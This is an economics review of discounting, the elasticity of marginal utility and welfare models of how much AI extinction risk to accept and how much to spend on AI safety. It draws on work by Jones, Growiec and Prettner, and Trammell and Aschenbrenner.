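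If the boom is certain but only half the population shares in it, the average weight on a dollar lost by each person is again 0.50. Ye and colleagues leave the distribution of income out of DICE-AI, although they note that a rising capital share often goes with wider inequality. If AI gains go mostly to owners of capital, discounting at the average growth rate gives too little weight to losses that ordinary workers bear.

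Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, half the standard rate, for projects whose benefits come mainly when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparation. The argument that the future will be richer gives little reason to discount those benefits, because they arrive when people are poor.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

AI could make many things abundant, but not everything. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan 2026) lists land, minerals, care, human attention and the capacity of ecosystems among the things that might stay scarce. As people get richer, they will probably pay more for each unit of these goods. If the price of one of them rises at rate p relative to other goods, a planner who values it at today's price should discount it at ρ − p.

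Freeman and Groom recommend assuming that the value of what ecosystems provide grows as fast as income, unless there is better evidence for a particular case. Then p equals g, and the rate is δ + (η − 1)g, the same as for a loss of a fixed share of consumption. For example, a woodland might provide benefits worth $1,000 a year at today's prices. With growth of 10 per cent and η = 2, losing a year of those benefits 30 years from now counts as $48 today, compared with $2.40 for an ordinary $1,000 loss. With η = 1, the figures are $970 and $48.

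The British Treasury already made a version of this adjustment by discounting health benefits at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.5, reasoning that a year of good health doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. Freeman and Groom prefer to put a money value on health that rises by about 2 per cent a year and then use the normal rate, which gives nearly the same result under the old guidance. I expect the difference to matter more if growth speeds up, because the 1.5 per cent rate doesn't change with growth, while the rising money value requires a fresh estimate of how much more people will pay for health as their incomes grow.

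The assumption that p equals g is only a default. The price of a scarce good will rise more slowly if AI finds good substitutes for it, and faster if people's willingness to pay for it outpaces their income. Freeman and Groom also say that some losses, such as extinctions, call for methods that deal directly with irreversibility.

### What interest rates imply about AI growth

Chow and colleagues use Ramsey's formula to ask whether investors expect an AI boom. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which raises interest rates. With η = 1 and δ at 1 per cent, growth of 1 per cent implies a real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent. Expecting extinction would also raise rates, because people would have no future to save for.

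To test the link, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional growth forecasts. They used inflation-linked bonds where these existed and otherwise subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, which gave them data from up to 89 countries. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.2 to 1 point higher, with an average of 0.53 across their regressions. In the simplest model, this average is an estimate of η, and it is much lower than the estimates from taxes or happiness surveys.

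The direction of the relationship was consistent, but expected growth explained at most 27 per cent of the variation in interest rates, and often only 1 or 2 per cent. The evidence is also correlational. Chow and colleagues planned a causal test using patent announcements but had not finished it in their November 2023 draft. The data come from economies with ordinary growth rates, so applying the results to growth of 10 or 30 per cent is a large extrapolation.

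Chow and colleagues discuss several reasons why rates might stay low even if investors expect a boom. If the boom is uncertain enough, the variance term in the formula can outweigh the higher expected growth. People might also care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so a boom that raises everyone's consumption equally would leave an extra dollar as valuable as before. Or AI might keep creating new goods that people badly want, a possibility the economist Philip Trammell has modelled. Extra money keeps its value in the last two cases, so they also undermine the argument that AI growth will make the future richer.

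Share prices are harder to interpret. A share in the whole economy's profits grows at about g, but investors discount it at δ + ηg, so its value depends on δ + (η − 1)g, as with a proportional loss. If η is above 1, expecting faster growth lowers share prices. (One sentence in the draft states this condition backwards, but the example after it is correct.) A boom in AI companies' shares can also reflect hopes for those companies rather than for the whole economy.

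Freeman and Groom report that real yields on British government bonds in June 2026 were 1.7 per cent over ten years and 2.2 per cent over 30. With their values for δ, η and rare disasters, the 30-year yield implies growth of just under 1.8 per cent a year. If investors expected 10 per cent, the average coefficient of 0.53 implies that real rates would be more than 4 percentage points higher, which would be easy to notice. But with the lowest coefficient, they would be only about 1.6 points higher. The ten-year British yield has risen by more than that since the end of 2022, when it was −0.2 per cent, and Freeman and Groom attribute the very low yields of earlier years partly to central banks' bond purchases. Bond yields are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect growth of 30 per cent, but weaker evidence that they don't expect 10 per cent.

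## Collapse and extinction in models of AI growth, 2020 to 2026

Suppose AI makes people 20 times as rich as they are today, and then a disaster cuts their consumption to half of today's level. With η = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, the utility of consumption c is −1/c, so utility falls from −0.05 to −2, a loss of 1.95. The marginal method, which works only for small losses, multiplies the lost consumption, 19.5, by the marginal utility of people that rich, 1/400. This gives about 0.05, one-fortieth of the actual loss. People today would lose only 1 unit of utility by falling to the same level, because their utility starts at −1.

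Modeling extinction requires comparing living with not living, and a utility function of −1/c can't do this. Economists usually set the utility of death at zero and add a constant to the utility of living. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones chose this constant based on the roughly $10 million that Americans typically place on a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), which these figures put at about 6 today. With η = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a value of 6 makes utility 7 − 1/c.

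A year of life is then worth 6 units of utility today and 6.95 when people are 20 times as rich, and its value stays below 7 however rich they become. Since losing a year of life is slightly worse for richer people, only δ can discount that loss. With Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent, a year of life lost a century from now by someone 20 times as rich as we are counts for 6.3 units, slightly more than a year lost today.

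### AI with a yearly risk of extinction

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to g, but each year of use has a probability h of ending humanity. (Jones writes γ for η and δ for h.) The planner chooses how many years of AI growth to take. All the growth and risk from those years arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant for ever.

1. One more year of AI raises consumption by g in every later year.
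2. It also brings a probability h of losing all those later years, each worth v(c) years of consumption.
3. Using AI is worthwhile as long as h·v(c) is less than g, so the planner stops when v(c) = g/h.

Population and δ affect the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel out. With g = 10 per cent and h = 1 per cent, the planner uses AI until v has risen from 6 to 10:

| η | Years of use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
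|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At η = 1, v is 6 + ln c, so consumption must rise 55-fold for v to reach 10. At η = 2, v is 7c − 1, and a 57 per cent rise in consumption is enough.

If h is 2 per cent, g/h is 5. Jones fits every version of the model to a value of life, v, of 6 today. Since this is already above 5, the planner never uses AI, whatever η is. The planner would start only if h were at most 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent. In this model, η therefore affects when to stop using AI but not whether to start.

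Jones made up the values of h for illustration, and lower values widen the gap between η = 1 and η = 2. With h at 0.5 per cent, under the same condition, a planner with η = 1 uses AI for 140 years and accepts a 50 per cent risk of extinction, which is more than the planner accepts with h at 1 per cent. A planner with η = 2 stops after 11 years, at a risk of about 5 per cent.

### One gamble on extinction

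Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year. Future utility is discounted at 2 per cent a year, with 1 point for mortality and 1 point for time preference minus the birth rate. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which the planner still adopts AI.

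Jones reports cutoffs for η = 1.01, 2 and 3, but the best-known recent estimates of η are between about 1.2 and 1.5. The rows for 1.25 and 1.5 below come from putting those values into his formula.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
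| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

For infinite consumption with unchanged mortality, the formula is

cutoff = 1/(1 + (η−1)v) × 1/(1 + (η−1)g₀/d),

where g₀ is growth without AI and d is the total discount rate. With η = 2, v = 6 and both rates at 2 per cent, it works as follows:

1. Utility is 6 today and can't exceed 7, so infinite consumption adds 1 unit, a seventh of what the survivors then have. This is the first fraction.
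2. Ordinary growth would also bring people closer to 7. In present value it delivers half of the possible gain without AI, so the second fraction is 1/2.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1/14, or 7.1 per cent.

When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1. But the planner can still take large risks when η is above 1, as the middle rows show. At 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommended to the British Treasury, the planner would accept about a one-in-six chance of extinction for 10 per cent growth.

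*American Economic Review: Insights* published Jones's paper in 2024. In his August 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones summarised the published results as a 33 per cent risk with η = 1, and 2 per cent or less with η = 2 or 3. The 2 per cent figure fits the working paper's cutoff for η = 3 but is well below its 4.9 per cent cutoff for η = 2, so the 4.9 per cent entry in the table may be too high.

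### Longer lives and whose lives count

The last column of the table shows Jones's main exception. If AI also halves mortality, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. Extra years of life aren't subject to the upper limit on utility as extra consumption is, so even a planner with η = 3 would accept about a one in four risk of extinction.

Lower discounting reduces the cutoff if AI has no effect on mortality, but raises it if AI halves mortality. Without the mortality benefit, cutting d from 2 to 0.55 per cent lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption at η = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, and the cutoff approaches zero as d does. Ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off as AI could, so a patient planner sees little reason to risk extinction to reach that level sooner. With mortality halved, the same cut in d raises the cutoff from 30 to 91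 per cent, because the planner gives more weight to the extra years of life.

These results depend on who is counted. Jones adds up the utility of everyone who will ever live and holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality means a larger population. If births fell as much as deaths, the two changes would cancel out in his formula, and the cutoff would return from 29 per cent to 4.9 per cent. Jones replies with an example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, which justifies accepting a risk of up to 50 per cent if utility is summed without discounting. But the benefit in this example also comes entirely from having more people alive at once.

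In Jones's model, people who count only their own lives can accept an extinction risk of up to 29 per cent, even without a larger population. Their 2 per cent discount rate combines 1 point of impatience with a 1 per cent yearly chance of dying, so they benefit if AI halves that chance. Anyone who gives future people equal weight has much less reason to accept the risk. If the population stays constant and the discount rate δ is 0.1 per cent, the highest acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth at η = 2 is about 0.5 per cent, whether or not AI makes people live longer. I think the model's result depends mainly on how much weight future people get, and no estimate of η can settle that.

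Jones also notes that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give one reason for treating the two differently. A family can replace members who die by having children, but extinction ends the family line. In their model, a selfish person discounts the future for both risks, while a family whose births exactly replace its deaths discounts it only for the risk of extinction.

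The choice in Jones's model is also between AI now and no AI ever. He acknowledges that waiting might be better if the risk can be reduced, and judging by his own numbers, even a small reduction could justify a short wait. With η = 2, 10 per cent growth and halved mortality, a planner facing a 10 per cent risk should wait a year if doing so lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post that adds pauses to Jones's model, was corrected in August 2025 because an error in the original code had hidden cases in which a pause is the best policy.

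### How much a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a utility function similar to Jones's but reach far more cautious conclusions. They consider growth of 30 per cent a year after an AI takeover, compared with 1.75 per cent without one, and discount utility at 3 per cent. At η = 2 their planner accepts a risk of at most about one in 100,000. At η = 1 the limit is 45 per cent, and at η = 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

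Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is just enough to survive, instead of fitting it to what people pay for safety. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The table shows the resulting values of v, and what the cutoffs would be if v were 6 at every η, as in Jones's model.

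| η | Their cutoff | Implied v | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

(Their text gives 0.0028 per cent for η = 1.5, but their table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, a v of 47,000 makes one year of life worth nearly $1.9 billion. People's choices about safety imply a far lower value. The one-in-100,000 cutoff is therefore weak evidence that η = 2 rules out nearly all AI risk.

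Jones's figure is also uncertain, but within a much narrower range. In his 2025 work he puts average consumption at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which lowers v to about 4.5 and raises the cutoff for infinite consumption at η = 2 from 7.1 to 9.1 per cent. Doubling v from 6 to 12 would lower the cutoff to 3.8 per cent.

A planner who accepts a large risk may still be willing to give up a great deal to remove it. In Growiec and Prettner's model with η = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The same planner would choose AI over no AI even if it were certain to kill everyone after 43 years. The planner makes both choices because the AI boom makes people so rich.

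### Utility far outside observed incomes

All these models assume that η is the same at every level of consumption, including levels nobody has ever experienced. This causes problems even at incomes we can observe. Jones's function for η = 2, 7 − 1/c, reaches zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. At η = 3 it reaches zero at about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and the function implies that they would be better off dead. This is clearly wrong, so if v is 6 for an average American, η can't be 2 or 3 at every lower level of consumption. Jones notes that v shouldn't fall below 1, because people would give up their consumption to stay alive.

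The function also implies that infinite consumption would add no more to utility than the rise from half of today's American consumption to today's level did. In his slides, Jones defends rapidly diminishing returns by pointing out that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV. That is a fair point about more of the same goods, but much of the gain from past growth came from new goods, such as antibiotics. If goods invented by AI raised the ceiling on utility by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7 to about 16 per cent.

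Nobody has data on how people value consumption at 50 times the American average, so choosing between a ceiling of 7 and no ceiling is mostly a guess. Studies of tax systems and reported happiness can't settle the choice because they only cover incomes that people already have.

Jones's model also implies that people will disagree about AI according to how rich they are, which a model with a single planner at average consumption cannot show. At η = 2, someone with half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and would use AI at any yearly risk below 4 per cent, while someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse above about 0.8 per cent.

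### Buying safety

Jones's 2025 paper of the same name as his slides asks a different question: if AI is coming anyway, how much should society spend to make it safer? He sets η at 2 and values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. At the best level of spending s, as a share of income,

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life,

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

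The full model gives a much higher figure because it assumes spending is more effective. In the baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

This result gives no weight to future generations. Adding one future generation the size of today's population raises the figure to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about risk, effectiveness and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

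The choice of η makes little difference to this result. Jones's baseline equation gives spending of about 18 per cent of GDP with η = 1 and about 14 per cent with η = 3. The model takes the value of life directly from people's choices about safety, so η only determines how much utility people lose by giving up consumption now. Someone unsure whether η is 1 or 3 can still be fairly confident that the risk is worth reducing, even though they should be very unsure whether to gamble on AI.

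A higher η makes people willing to spend a larger share of their consumption on safety as they get richer. Suppose people with Jones's utility functions can pay to lower their chance of losing the coming year of life by 0.1 percentage points. Today they would give up about 0.6 per cent of a year's consumption for this, whatever η is. When they are 20 times as rich, they would give up about 12 per cent if η is 2, but only 0.9 per cent if η is 1.

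Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build this effect into a model of technological progress. Growth first raises the yearly existential risk, which later falls as richer societies sacrifice more consumption for safety. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in some studies of pollution. Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft traced the idea to a model by Nancy Stokey, in which pollution follows such a curve if the marginal utility of consumption falls fast enough. A high η is therefore a reason to expect growth to eventually make people safer in this model, whereas in Jones's model it counts against gambling on AI.

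In a 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stopping growth is perfectly safe. If existing technology already carries an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, keeping technology at that level for 1,000 years gives a 63 per cent chance of extinction. If the risk is instead 1 per cent a year for a decade and zero afterwards, the chance is less than 10 per cent. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and may be high.

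This is a good objection to Jones's models, which treat a world without AI as safe. But it supports faster AI development only if wealth leads to more safety soon enough. The 2024 version finds that faster growth lowers total risk when it speeds up all technologies equally, but can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration is itself dangerous. An AI boom may speed up dangerous capabilities more than safety research. Competing companies may also spend much less on safety than a planner would, even if everyone is rich enough to afford it.
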